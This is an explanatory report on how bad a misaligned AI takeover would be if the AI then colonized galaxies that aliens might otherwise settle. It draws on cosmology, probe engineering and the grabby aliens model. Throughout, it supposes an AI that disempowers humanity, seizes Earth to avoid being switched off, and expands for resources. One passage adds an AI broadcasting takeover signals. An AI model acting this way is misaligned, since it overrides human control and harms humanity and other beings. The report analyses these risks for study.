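# Misaligned AI expansion and the fate of potential alien civilizations

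## The question and the quantities it turns on

In this report, a misaligned AI is one that takes lasting control of Earth's future and pursues goals that people would not endorse on reflection. Much of the discussion of this danger concerns what humanity would lose. But an AI able to take over a planet could probably also build spacecraft, and if it spread from star to star, it would use up places that other civilizations might otherwise have settled. How much worse this makes a takeover than ordinary extinction depends on facts about cosmology and biology, and on a judgement about what alien societies would be worth.

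Suppose the AI's probes reach a galaxy a little under a billion light years away about a billion years from now, dismantle its planets, and use the material and the starlight for whatever the AI wants. Without the probes, the galaxy might have stayed empty until its stars burned out. Settlers from another world might instead have arrived three billion years later and built a good or terrible society, or an AI that had overthrown its own makers might have come in their place. One of the galaxy's planets may even have animals on it already, whose descendants would have been the settlers. The AI's arrival takes nothing from anyone else if the galaxy would have stayed empty, but the loss is enormous if a flourishing society would have filled it. No one can tell which is true of a particular galaxy, so the best anyone can do is estimate averages over a great many of them.

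### The region at stake and the silent sky

The reachable universe is the set of galaxies that a probe leaving Earth now could ever reach. Their number is large but finite, because the expansion of space is speeding up and distant galaxies recede until nothing sent from Earth could ever catch them. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) calculates that light leaving Earth now could reach only galaxies that are today within 16.5 billion light years, and no probe could go farther. Fewer than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can currently observe are within that distance, and the share is shrinking. The limit depends on the standard cosmological model, in which the acceleration continues, and may not hold if that model is wrong.

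The main evidence on whether anybody else would settle these galaxies is that nobody has found a sign of another civilization, here or in the sky. This Fermi observation, named for the physicist Enrico Fermi, is more surprising than it looks. Hanson (1998) pointed out in *The Great Filter* that life on Earth has moved into every niche it could fill, and that a few willing colonists are enough to start an expansion even if the rest of their society would rather stay at home. Colonists would also change what they settled, such as by enclosing stars to capture their light or taking asteroids apart. Yet lifeless physical processes account very well for the stars and galaxies that astronomers have studied.

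Hanson inferred that at least one step from dead matter to an expanding civilization must be extremely improbable. The steps he listed are, in order, a suitable star system, self-reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, present-day humanity and the expansion itself. The Great Filter is whatever makes it so unlikely that dead matter gets through all of them. If the filter is severe enough, the galaxy in the example stays empty forever unless something from Earth goes there.

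A somewhat weaker filter would also fit the silence, because the Fermi observation covers only civilizations that had time to reach Earth or to be seen from it. Others could have started too far away or could start later. Brian Tomasik's Reducing Suffering essay *Ranking explanations of the Fermi paradox* gives this as a reason to ask whether aliens will ever exist, which may matter more than whether they exist now. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of how astronomers might detect alien technology, notes that one ambitious civilization among hundreds of galaxies would be enough to set off an expansion across many of them, though this is not evidence that any such civilization exists.

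### Three outcomes

This question involves three possible futures for Earth. In an aligned expansion, humanity, or successors whose goals people would endorse on reflection, settles other star systems and galaxies. In a takeover with expansion, a misaligned AI takes control and settles them instead. In extinction without expansion, humanity dies out and nothing from Earth spreads into space, at least for a very long time.

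A takeover with expansion differs from extinction without expansion in whether anything leaves Earth, regardless of what caused the disaster. A pandemic that killed everyone would leave nobody to launch probes, and an AI might bring about the same result. *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards*, a 2025 essay, observes that destroying humanity is easier than destroying it and surviving afterwards, so AIs will probably be able to do the first before they can do the second. Developers may also train early systems to put little weight on their own survival. A catastrophe that left neither humans nor AI to expand would count as extinction. However, a misaligned AI that kept some humans alive on Earth while it took the galaxies would count as a takeover with expansion, because the survivors would have no say in what happened to the galaxies.

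People who bring aliens into the comparison tend to have one of two thoughts. The consoling one is that if civilizations are common, another may settle the region when humanity does not. On this view, extinction would still be terrible for the people who die, but it would do less damage to the long future of the universe than if Earth were alone.

The other consideration makes a takeover look worse. *Alien colonization of Earth's impact*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supposes that there is one advanced civilization for every hundred galaxies, and that each can reach its neighbours' hundred as well as its own. If an engineered disease wipes out humanity, a neighbour may eventually do something worthwhile with Earth's hundred, but if an AI from Earth already holds them, it will probably keep them for itself. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* adds the more speculative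 danger that the AI might broadcast radio signals designed to take over any civilization that receives them, since signals travel faster than ships.

These thoughts are usually offered as rivals, but both assume that someone else would come. If that is true, less is lost to extinction than it seems, and an AI takeover deprives someone besides humanity; if it is false, extinction leaves the galaxies empty and a takeover deprives only humanity. Settling the argument therefore requires a way to write down how much would go to others and what they would do with it.

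### A simple model

Let V be the volume of space that an expansion from Earth would claim before others arrive. It is smaller than the reachable universe if other civilizations get to part of that region first. Let h be the value of each unit of volume under an aligned Earth civilization, m its value under a misaligned AI from Earth, and a its value under aliens or their successors. The last quantity needed is f, the recovered share, which is the fraction of V that other civilizations would eventually settle if nothing expanded from Earth. The three outcomes then have these values:

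| Outcome | What happens to V | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned expansion | Humanity or its chosen successors settle it | V·h |
| Takeover with expansion | The misaligned AI settles it | V·m |
| Extinction without expansion | Others settle a share f, and the rest stays empty | V·f·a |

The alien term appears only in the extinction row because V, by definition, includes only space that Earth's expansion would reach first. If that expansion happens, aliens get none of V. They get whatever lies outside V in all three outcomes, so that space cancels when outcomes are compared. For example, if another civilization would reach the galaxy from the earlier example in half a billion years, well before the AI, that galaxy is outside V, and nothing that happens on Earth changes who gets it.

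Two of the symbols are easy to misread. The recovered share is a fraction of a volume, not the probability that aliens turn up. The Reducing Suffering essay explains that a civilization that sets out later can reach fewer galaxies because they have moved further apart, so much of V might stay empty even if aliens are certain to arise eventually. The symbol a is an average over everything that might be running an alien region, including AIs that escaped their makers' control. It would therefore be a mistake to compare a misaligned AI from Earth with aliens who are all assumed to have kept control of their AIs.

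Any of h, m and a can be negative if the region would contain more suffering than good. Empty space counts as zero. If the AI destroys living planets inside V as it expands, that loss lowers m.

Compared with an aligned expansion, extinction loses V·(h − f·a) and a takeover loses V·(h − m). A takeover is worse than extinction exactly when m is less than f·a, meaning that the AI would create less value from the average unit of V than the rest of the universe would have created from it if humanity had gone extinct. If m is zero, a takeover is worse whenever f·a is positive.

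f and a do not appear in the loss from a takeover, V·(h − m), because an aligned civilization that claimed the same volume would displace the same aliens. If it chose to leave them room, h would have to include the value of doing so. The displacement would count against the AI if the alternative were that nothing left Earth.

One can also set the world in which nothing leaves Earth at zero and measure everything from there. An aligned expansion is then worth V·(h − f·a) and a takeover V·(m − f·a). The differences between outcomes are the same as before, but a takeover by an AI that creates nothing of value now has a negative score. This is the sense in which *Updating the importance* calls misaligned AIs net negative. That essay sets an aligned expansion at 1 and a misaligned one at 0, and writes the expected value of the future as

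U = S·A + (1 − S)·C

where S is the probability that anything from Earth expands, A is the probability that the expansion is aligned if it happens, and C is the value that aliens would produce if it does not. With V set to one unit, C is the same thing as f·a. The essay takes C to be a fraction of what an expansion from Earth would be worth on average, with the misaligned ones counted in the average, and so it allows for alien failures too.

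Nobody knows any of these quantities well, and V and f are linked. If civilizations are common, others reach most galaxies before anything from Earth does, so V is small. They would soon have reached the remaining galaxies too, so f is close to one. If civilizations are extremely rare, V is vast and f is near zero. Someone unsure how common civilizations are should calculate V·f·a for each possibility and then average the results. Multiplying the average V by the average f would give too high a figure, because it would combine the large V from cases where civilizations are rare with the high f from cases where they are common.

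The model makes three large, questionable assumptions. The first is that whoever arrives first keeps the territory. Hanson similarly expected a lasting expansion to stop only where it met another of similar strength, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the related point that a first mover on Earth could begin settling space before anyone could intercept it. But a stronger latecomer might still take the territory by force, or the two sides might trade. The second assumption is that value grows in proportion to resources, so that twice as many galaxies are worth twice as much, which many people do not believe. The third is that the welfare of aliens counts. For someone who cares only about humanity and its descendants, a is zero, and a takeover is worse than extinction only if m is negative.

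The model also leaves out delay. Aliens who arrive billions of years after Earth's probes would have had less time to use what they find, though the Reducing Suffering essay estimates that late emergence changes the total by a factor of only about two.

### Where the question came from

Tomasik (2011) made a version of this comparison well before anyone wrote it in these symbols. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, an essay he revised until 2019, he asked whether it would be better for Earth to colonize space or to leave it to whoever might come later. He counted only suffering, so all his values were negative or zero. He supposed for the sake of argument that humane colonists would cause half as much suffering as random aliens, and that a rogue AI from Earth would cause as much as the aliens. Earth's expansion would then be the lesser evil only if later alien colonization was quite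 likely (more than 75%, when he gave the humane colonists an even chance of keeping control). He doubted that anyone could be so confident about aliens. His probability that others would come corresponds roughly to f, and his rogue AI has its own term, like m.

From about 2019, the question spread to online forums, especially the Effective Altruism Forum, whose members debate how to do the most good with limited money and time. Contributors there began to connect estimates of how common civilizations are to the choice between preventing extinction and preventing a takeover. A commenter on the post with the hundred-galaxy example accepted the basic reasoning but warned that many AI catastrophes might still leave space open to aliens.

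The subject reached a wider audience during *Existential Choices Debate Week*, which the same forum held from 17 to 23 March 2025. Participants debated whether extra effort does more good by making extinction less likely or by improving the futures in which humanity survives. The organizers defined extinction as the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth, including AI, so a takeover by an AI that went on to settle the galaxies counted as a matter of the future's quality rather than as extinction. Some voters objected that this definition was far from the ordinary meaning, and at least one voted on the ordinary meaning instead.

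## How far an AI from Earth could expand

### Which AIs would leave Earth

A misaligned AI that took over Earth would harm other civilizations only if it then expanded into space. The usual argument that it would expand depends very little on its goals. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones because these are useful to all of them, an idea he called instrumental convergence. Matter and energy are useful for making paperclips, proving theorems or guarding a planet, and nearly all the matter and energy within reach of Earth is outside the solar system. An AI that can always serve its goals a little better with more resources therefore has a reason to expand beyond the solar system.

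An AI with a modest-sounding goal may still have reason to expand. Bostrom imagined an AI whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use further resources to check and recheck that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less than the last, but the AI will keep going if checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the companion website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends the point to AIs with many goals. Even if all but one of the goals are easy to satisfy, the remaining one is enough reason to want the rest of the universe. An AI that wanted to protect something forever would also want defences against aliens who might arrive millions of years later.

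These examples assume an AI that acts on any improvement, however tiny. An AI that stopped when it was confident enough might never leave the solar system, and neither might one that cared only about the near future. Light takes about 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, so an AI that discounted the future by even a hundredth of 1% a year would see practically no value in sending a probe there, though it might still settle nearby stars. Bostrom argued that discounting would not halt an expansion, since it reduces the present value of the resources used for a probe launched in 100 million years as much as the present value of what the probe would gather. But he allowed for a constant factor, the discounting between launch and arrival, which is enormous for travel between galaxies.

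Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that showing power would be useful to an AI does not show that the AI would disempower humanity to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. This objection casts serious doubt on whether an AI would take over Earth, but less on whether it would expand afterward. An AI that had taken lasting control of Earth would already have been willing to disempower humanity, and it could settle empty galaxies without taking them from anyone. Moral concern would hold it back only if it cared about civilizations that might otherwise have arisen there later. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is also cautious about how much instrumental convergence predicts, but concludes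 that it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Still, an AI might seize Earth for a limited reason, such as to stop people from switching it off, and want nothing further.

An AI would leave the galaxies open to others if it stayed in the solar system, or if it destroyed humanity along with the power stations it depended on. But an AI could also take the galaxies from aliens without having any use for them. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a civilization that would be content to leave the universe empty, but fills it with police probes because it fears what rivals or its own runaways might do there.

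### From one planet to billions of galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg devote most of their paper to calculating what such an expansion would require. They asked whether humanity could send probes to every reachable galaxy using only technology that known physics allows and that either copies something in nature or automates something people can do. An AI in control of Earth's industry could follow the same plan.

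The payload of each probe is a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself and other equipment from local material. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed it would weigh 30 grams, reasoning that an acorn weighing about a gram can build an oak tree and that the replicator's plans and software would take up only a few grams at the storage density of DNA. Their upper limit was 500 tonnes, taken from a cautious 1980 design.

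The energy would come from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and collectors orbiting the Sun. Machines would start with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet, launch the material into orbit and turn it into collectors. These would beam back power for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that the collectors turn a third of the sunlight they receive into usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, that each batch takes five years to process and put in place, and that half of Mercury's material is suitable for building collectors. Under these assumptions, growth is exponential and Mercury would be used up in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

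The swarm would then power fixed launchers, such as long magnetic guns or lasers, so that the probes need no fuel to speed up. They still need fuel to stop. The relativistic rocket equation gives the speed v that a rocket can shed:

v = c · tanh[(u/c) · ln(m₀/m₁)]

Here c is the speed of light, u is the effective speed of the exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are the masses before and after braking. The masses are inside a logarithm, so a moderate increase in speed can require a huge increase in fuel. With nuclear fission, stopping a 30-gram replicator travelling at half the speed of light requires a probe of 31 tonnes. At 80% of the speed of light, fission would require 32 million tonnes, while nuclear fusion, with its faster exhaust, would require only 14 tonnes.

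On arrival, the replicator would land on an asteroid, build more machines, use material from a local planet to build a swarm, and launch probes at all the galaxy's stars at almost the same time. In older models of space settlement, colonists hopped from one star to the next. With direct launches, two or three generations of replicators are enough to reach nearly every star.

| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Braking rocket | Mass of each probe | Probes per galaxy | Galaxies reached | Time to power all launches |
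|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 35 tonnes | 2 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 2 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 40 | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

These times are based on launchers that lose half the energy and a swarm that devotes all its power to launching. With 500-tonne replicators, the longest time becomes 11,400 years. A society that used only a small fraction of its power could do the same over a longer period.

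### Where the engineering could fail

Armstrong and Sandberg considered rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the most vulnerable parts of their design. They assumed that a fission rocket could extract 90% of the theoretically available energy, although they estimated that reactor designs of the time could extract little more than 50%. By the rocket equation, an efficiency of 50% would increase the mass of each fission probe about a hundredfold, to about 3,500 tonnes. The launches would then take about two days instead of half an hour, which would barely delay the expansion. Probes might also save fuel by braking against the target galaxy's magnetic field, but Armstrong and Sandberg left this out to keep their assumptions conservative.

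Dust is a bigger worry. At 99% of the speed of light, hitting a grain of about a billionth of a gram would release as much energy as a grenade. For one probe to arrive on average, the number launched must be

R = exp(d·A·ρ)

where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. Armstrong and Sandberg found that R is about 31 for the farthest galaxies, and rounded it up to 40. If there were ten times as many grains, R would be 31 to the tenth power, or hundreds of trillions of probes per galaxy.

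They thought that leaving the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, would then become problematic. But by their formula, 31 probes would still be enough to reach a galaxy a tenth as far away, and the survivors could build more probes there. Slower probes would also be safer because only larger grains could destroy them. Dustier space would therefore shorten each hop, and perhaps reduce how far the AI could expand, but it would not confine the AI to the Local Group.

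Accumulated copying errors might also limit how far the replicators spread. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) offers a toy model in which, after n generations, the machines work only qⁿ as well as the originals, with q slightly below one. With the paper's chosen numbers, copying fails after 45 generations. Each generation travels only about five light years, so the expansion never gets beyond 225 light years.

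Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs only two or three generations of probes, but a 30-gram seed must double about 35 times after it arrives to become even a million tonnes of machinery. If each machine copied the one before it, errors could build up and ruin the project at its first stop. To prevent this, the replicators would have to check every copy against the original plans, as computers already do with data. Nothing in physics forbids these checks, or the self-repair and spare probes that Ord suggests for the long journeys. However, nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, let alone one that still works after a billion years in space.

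### Comoving distance and the edge of reach

A distant galaxy keeps receding while a probe is on its way, so the probe must travel farther than the galaxy's distance today. Cosmologists therefore use comoving distance, which factors out the expansion of space and is set equal to the ordinary distance today. A galaxy that is now 10 billion light years away will stay at a comoving distance of about 10 billion light years. With the cosmological values that Ord uses, light leaving Earth now would reach it in about 16 billion years, when its ordinary distance would be about 27 billion light years. A probe that kept up 80% of the speed of light would take about 24 billion years.

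As the expansion accelerates, each further billion years of travel covers less comoving distance than the last. The total that light can ever cover approaches 16.5 billion light years, which is why Ord's limit has that value. He estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are inside it, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. A probe that maintains a fixed fraction of the speed of light can cover the same fraction of the distance. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a top speed of 10% of light speed would give access to only a thousandth of the region. (The empty sky may itself be evidence that expanding civilizations move much faster than that.)

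Maintaining speed takes effort, because the expansion of space slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast all the way. Probes that stopped at galaxies along the route and launched again would get much farther:

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Reach if the probe coasts | Reach if it regains speed along the way |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 billion light years | 8.3 billion light years |
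| 80% | 7.6 billion light years | 13.2 billion light years |
| 99% | 13.3 billion light years | 16.3 billion light years |

At 80% of the speed of light, a probe that regains speed can reach about five times the volume of one that doesn't, and the probe in the example arrives only if it regains speed. Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts are also low because they include only bright galaxies, based on an estimate from *A Map of the Universe* (Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues, 2005). With Ord's density of galaxies, Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes would reach about 9 billion galaxies, not 4 billion.

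An AI might choose to stop short of these limits. Nothing sent more than about 8.2 billion light years away could return or report back, so the AI could not check whether its most distant outposts still shared its goals. Armstrong and Sandberg expected little drift because there would be few generations of copying, but an AI that wanted certainty might see those outposts as future rivals.

All these distances depend on the expansion of space continuing to accelerate. Ord explains that if the acceleration died away, there might be no limit to the number of galaxies a probe could reach. An AI expanding from Earth would then eventually meet other expanding civilizations on every side, however rare they were, and these neighbours would determine the size of V.

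### When the probes leave

About three galaxies move permanently out of reach every year. That sounds like a reason to hurry, but it is only one part in five billion of the reachable volume. Ord gives the approximate losses for longer delays:

| Delay before departure | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

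A delay of centuries would therefore make almost no difference to how far the AI could expand. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledged that cooling Mercury's core during the mining might be a problem. But even if this extended the work from 31 years to 100,000, the AI would lose only about 0.002% of the galaxies it could otherwise reach. Delay would also matter little if a rival were expanding toward the AI at the same speed, because a million-year delay to either one would move their meeting place by less than half a million light years.

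There is good reason to use the same V for an aligned civilization and a misaligned AI. People could spend a thousand years deciding what to do with the galaxies and still reach almost all of them. Better goals also wouldn't slow the probes down, since the instructions would weigh a few grams whatever they contained.

Differences of billions of years matter much more. With probes that maintain about 80% of the speed of light, a civilization that arose five billion years ago could have reached 2.7 times the volume Earth can reach now, while one that arises ten billion years from now will be able to reach only 15% of it. A probe from Earth's position could reach the galaxy in the example only if it left within about four and a half billion years. If humanity died out and another intelligent species evolved on Earth 500 million years later, about a tenth of the galaxies reachable now would be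 out of that species' reach, and the starlight emitted in the meantime would also have gone unused.

A late start also gives competitors time to arrive first. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) concludes that early civilizations have a far greater chance of pre-empting later ones if they want to. An AI from Earth would have that advantage over a civilization that started a billion years later, but one that started a billion years earlier could already hold many of the galaxies the AI's probes were heading for.

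## The grabby aliens model

An AI that left Earth would keep expanding until it ran out of reachable galaxies or met another civilization. Which happened first would depend on how many other civilizations expand and when they start. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to estimate both.

In the grabby aliens model, a civilization is grabby if it expands fast, lasts, visibly changes the volume of space it holds and stops others from arising there. A quiet civilization lacks at least one of these traits, which makes it hard to see. The definition concerns only behaviour, so an AI that overthrew its makers and expanded in this way would be grabby, just as its makers would have been if they had done the same.

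The model has three parameters. One is the speed at which grabby civilizations expand, and the other two determine how many start at each date. Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, had already worked out the geometry of such expansions. Hanson and colleagues' main addition was a simple law for when civilizations start.

### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that the evolution of intelligent life depends on one or two hard steps, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. Later authors have usually proposed more steps. Most planets never get past the first step, but by luck a few complete them all while still habitable.

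Suppose a step has the same small chance of happening every year, and would take an average of τ₁ years if the planet lasted forever. If the planet is habitable for a much shorter time T, the chance that the step happens in time is about T/τ₁. If n such steps must happen one after another, the chance that all of them happen in time is about

P ≈ Tⁿ / (n! · τ₁ · τ₂ · … · τₙ)

The τs determine how rare success is, but they don't affect how the chance of success scales with T. Doubling T multiplies that chance by 2ⁿ.

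With n = 6, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Among planets habitable for 5 billion years, only one success in 64 would come in the first half of that period, while half would come in the last 550 million years. A planet habitable for 100 billion years would have 20 times as long, so its chance of producing a civilization would be 20⁶, or 64 million, times as high. If such planets are suitable for life at all, nearly all civilizations should arise on them, and most should arise tens of billions of years from now.

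Medical researchers have used the same mathematics for cancer since 1953. A human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous, and any particular cell is extremely unlikely to get them all within a lifetime. But a person has about 30 trillion cells, and about 40% of people develop cancer.

Easy steps and fixed delays use up some of the available time but do not change the power n. On the lucky planets, the average gap between hard steps is T/(n + 1), even if some steps are far harder than others, so one can estimate n from the history of a single planet.

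### Why humanity looks early

About 95% of stars will outlive the Sun, some of them by a factor of 2,000. Hanson and colleagues combined the hard-steps law with estimates of when stars form and how long their planets last. If civilizations never get in each other's way, the rate at which they appear at time t after the Big Bang is

α(t) = q ∫ (t − b)ⁿ⁻¹ · ρ(b) · [H(L) − H(t − b)] db

Here b is the date when a star formed, and ρ(b) is the rate at which suitable stars were forming then. The factor (t − b)ⁿ⁻¹ comes from the hard-steps law and gives the relative chance of completing the last step at age t − b. H is the share of planets with lifetimes up to a given length, so the bracket is the share of planets still habitable at age t − b with a total lifetime of at most L. The constant q makes the total equal to one.

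By this formula, more than 99% of civilizations would appear after today unless n is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. If n is 6, humanity would be among the earliest 11% even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years.

Hanson and colleagues proposed that the formula is mistaken in assuming that the first civilizations have no effect on later ones. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, most planets around long-lived stars will never produce civilizations, because other civilizations will already hold them. Any civilization that arises in unoccupied space must do so before the universe fills, so humanity's date would not be unusual. This deadline applies to every kind of planet, so the explanation does not require life elsewhere to follow the same path as life on Earth.

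### Fitting the three parameters

Hanson and colleagues estimated n from two gaps in Earth's habitable window. The window is about 5.4 billion years long, so the average gap should be 5.4/(n + 1) billion years. The first life appeared about 0.4 billion years after the planet became habitable, which gives n = 12.5. Complex life can survive on Earth for about another 1.1 billion years, which gives n = 3.9. They took 6 as a cautious middle estimate and 3 to 12 as the plausible range. The figure would be lower if long delays used up part of the window, and higher if life arrived from another planet where it had already passed some hard steps.

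To estimate the birth rate of grabby civilizations, they treated today's date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations start, because humanity has some chance of starting one within the next ten million years, an instant on this timescale. If grabby civilizations were far more frequent, the universe would have filled up long ago, and if they were far rarer, a typical one would start much later. Today's date therefore determines the rate to within a factor of about two. They argued that the date is informative even if humanity never expands. In their analogy, if you stood on a strange planet and judged that you could jump 1.3 metres high, compared with half a metre on Earth, you would learn something about the planet's gravity even if you never jumped.

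The speed estimate comes from the empty sky. According to the model, grabby civilizations hold a third to a half of the universe at the average date when a new one starts. From Earth, most of their regions would look much larger than the full Moon. Yet astronomers have not seen any, and high speed can explain this. Light from a civilization reaches Earth before its ships do, so humans can see it only if it started close enough for the light to have arrived but too far away for the ships to have arrived. For any starting date, the share of the space within range of light that is still out of range of ships is

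1 − (s/c)³

where s is the speed of expansion and c is the speed of light. The share is 99.9% at a tenth of the speed of light, 88% at half and 27% at nine tenths. Fast civilizations are therefore hard to catch in the act. Hanson and colleagues found that speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit the empty sky badly, and concluded that grabby civilizations probably expand at more than half the speed of light. This depends on their regions looking different from untouched space, which *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes.

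### The simulation and its results

The simulation scatters 100 million possible starting points at random through a box of space, with dates that follow the power law. It then checks them from earliest to latest and deletes any that an earlier surviving civilization would already have reached. The survivors are the grabby civilizations. The simulation uses comoving distances and rescales time to match, so every frontier moves at a constant speed despite the expansion of space.

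Each civilization expands in all directions until it meets another. Hanson and colleagues assumed that both then stop and keep what they have. They needed this assumption only to calculate final sizes, since a war between two grabby civilizations would not free any space for a new one to arise. To convert the simulation's times into years, they assumed humanity was equally likely to hold any place in the order of civilizations, from earliest to latest, and averaged the results.

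They estimated that grabby civilizations already hold 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that each will end up with between 10⁵ and 3×10⁷ galaxies. If humanity's descendants expanded, they would meet another civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The results for two particular combinations of power and speed show how much depends on the inputs:

| | n = 6, half the speed of light | n = 12, three quarters of the speed of light |
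|---|---|---|
| When the middle half of civilizations start, in years after the Big Bang | 15.3–21.2 billion | 13.5–16.0 billion |
| Middle half of estimates for the time until contact | 490 million–2.2 billion years | 190–880 million years |
| Chance of contact within 20 million years | About 1% | More than 1% |

The universe is 13.8 billion years old, so most grabby civilizations have yet to start in both cases. With a higher power, the starting dates are closer together, so each civilization has less space and less time before it meets a neighbour.

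Two simplifications affect the ranges. The simulations assume that space expands more slowly than it has recently, and correcting this has much the same effect as raising n, so the neighbours may be closer than in the main results. The power law is a poor approximation if humanity is one of the first grabby civilizations, unless n is large. Waits are longest and territories largest in those cases, so the upper ends of the ranges are the least reliable.

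### What an AI leaving now would get

Hanson and colleagues counted small galaxies as well as large ones. At the density they used, 10⁵ galaxies would fill a sphere with a radius of about 230 million light years, and 3×10⁷ would fill one of about 1.5 billion. The larger sphere is less than a thousandth of the reachable universe. So if the model is right, an AI from Earth would meet its neighbours long before the expansion of space stopped it, and V is a tiny fraction of the volume its probes could otherwise reach. The galaxy in the opening example, a little under a billion light years away, could be on either side of the border. An AI that left now might get more space than average, because the earliest civilizations tend to claim the most.

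The contact times assume that something from Earth expands towards its neighbours. If nothing did, the nearest neighbour would have to cover the whole distance and would arrive in roughly twice the time, about 400 million to 4 billion years from now. In this model, then, almost everything an AI from Earth took would otherwise have gone to someone else, possibly another misaligned AI. Olson listed an accidental AI catastrophe among the possible causes of an aggressive expansion, alongside deliberate decisions to gather resources.

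The model also limits how many quiet civilizations there could be. Suppose one in every R quiet civilizations becomes grabby. With n = 6, R would have to be more than 10,000 for it to be likely that the Milky Way has ever had at least one other quiet civilization. If each lasts a million years, R would have to be more than 10 million for one to be likely to be active there now. On average, R quiet civilizations arise in the space that one grabby civilization ends up holding, so an AI from Earth would find the remains of many more of them if R is large.

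The astrophysicist Avi Loeb took 10,000 to mean that humanity's chance of becoming grabby is below 1 in 10,000. In the blog post *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson replied that Loeb had the logic backwards. If the Milky Way has never had another civilization, 10,000 is an upper limit on R, and humanity's chance could be high.

### Were there any hard steps?

When Hanson and colleagues published the model, they knew of no published criticism of the idea that at least some steps in Earth's history were hard. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) have since criticized it in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Carter had assumed that the pace of evolution is unrelated to how long the Sun lasts. Mills and colleagues propose instead that the early Earth could not support complex life, and that each major advance came fairly soon after the oceans and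 atmosphere had changed enough to allow it. Humans would then have appeared late in Earth's history because geological change is slow.

The best biological evidence for hard steps is that some crucial innovations seem to have happened only once. The most popular candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that these are spaced fairly evenly, about 0.84 billion years apart on average, as the hard-steps model predicts. But they argue that an event can look unique without having been improbable.

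One reason is that other cases may have vanished. Biologists long thought that only one lineage of complex cells had acquired a photosynthetic compartment directly from free-living bacteria. Then they recognized that the amoeba *Paulinella* had done something very similar, 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, biologists would probably never have known about them. The first lineage to make an advance may also take over the niche and keep out later ones, or destroy the conditions that made the advance possible. For example, oxygen from photosynthesis ended the chemical environment in which life had begun.

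Mills and colleagues do not claim to have falsified the hard-steps model. Hanson's response, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, describes their alternative as a series of enabling and delay steps. His own model already allows for delays, but they do not add to n. If every step were of this kind, n would be zero and long-lived planets would lose their enormous advantage. Humanity would no longer look surprisingly early, and the model would not need a deadline to explain its date.

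Hanson had answered a similar argument from the astronomer David Kipping, who suggested that intelligence may be almost inevitable on a planet like Earth. In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson objected that the observable universe has about 10²⁴ stars, so intelligent life would then be everywhere unless planets like Earth are extremely rare. If it were everywhere, only a minuscule chance of expansion could explain why nobody has seen it, which he thought would be very bad news about humanity's future. He found it easier to believe that planets like Earth are very rare, or that life usually gets stuck early on. But even if such planets are very rare, that does not support the earliness argument, because their rarity would explain why nobody has seen aliens without the hard steps that produce the power law.

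Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, takes a position between the two. He keeps the hard steps but adds the time the planet needed to respond to them. After photosynthesis began producing oxygen, about half a billion years passed before it built up in the atmosphere, and after complex cells appeared, more than a billion years passed before animals spread. With these delays included, his model suggests only two or three hard steps.

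This weakens the earliness argument but does not remove it. Suppose there are two hard steps and 1.5 billion years of delay. A planet habitable for 5 billion years has 3.5 billion left for the hard steps, and one habitable for 100 billion years has 98.5 billion. The second planet is then about 800 times as likely to produce a civilization, rather than 64 million times. A lower n would also mean larger territories and longer waits for contact, so V would be larger than the main estimate.

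The Sun's age also suggests that the power n is low. Hanson and colleagues calculated that if planets can stay habitable for more than about 20 billion years and n is above about 4, fewer than a tenth of the civilizations that have arisen by now should have stars as young as the Sun. The other explanation for the Sun's late formation is that life began around an older star and later reached Earth.

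Better telescopes may help settle the question. Watson predicts that astronomers may find planets with atmospheres like the early Earth's, but probably none with an oxygen-rich atmosphere like today's. Finding many oxygen-rich atmospheres that clearly came from photosynthesis would be strong evidence that photosynthesis was not one of the hard steps.

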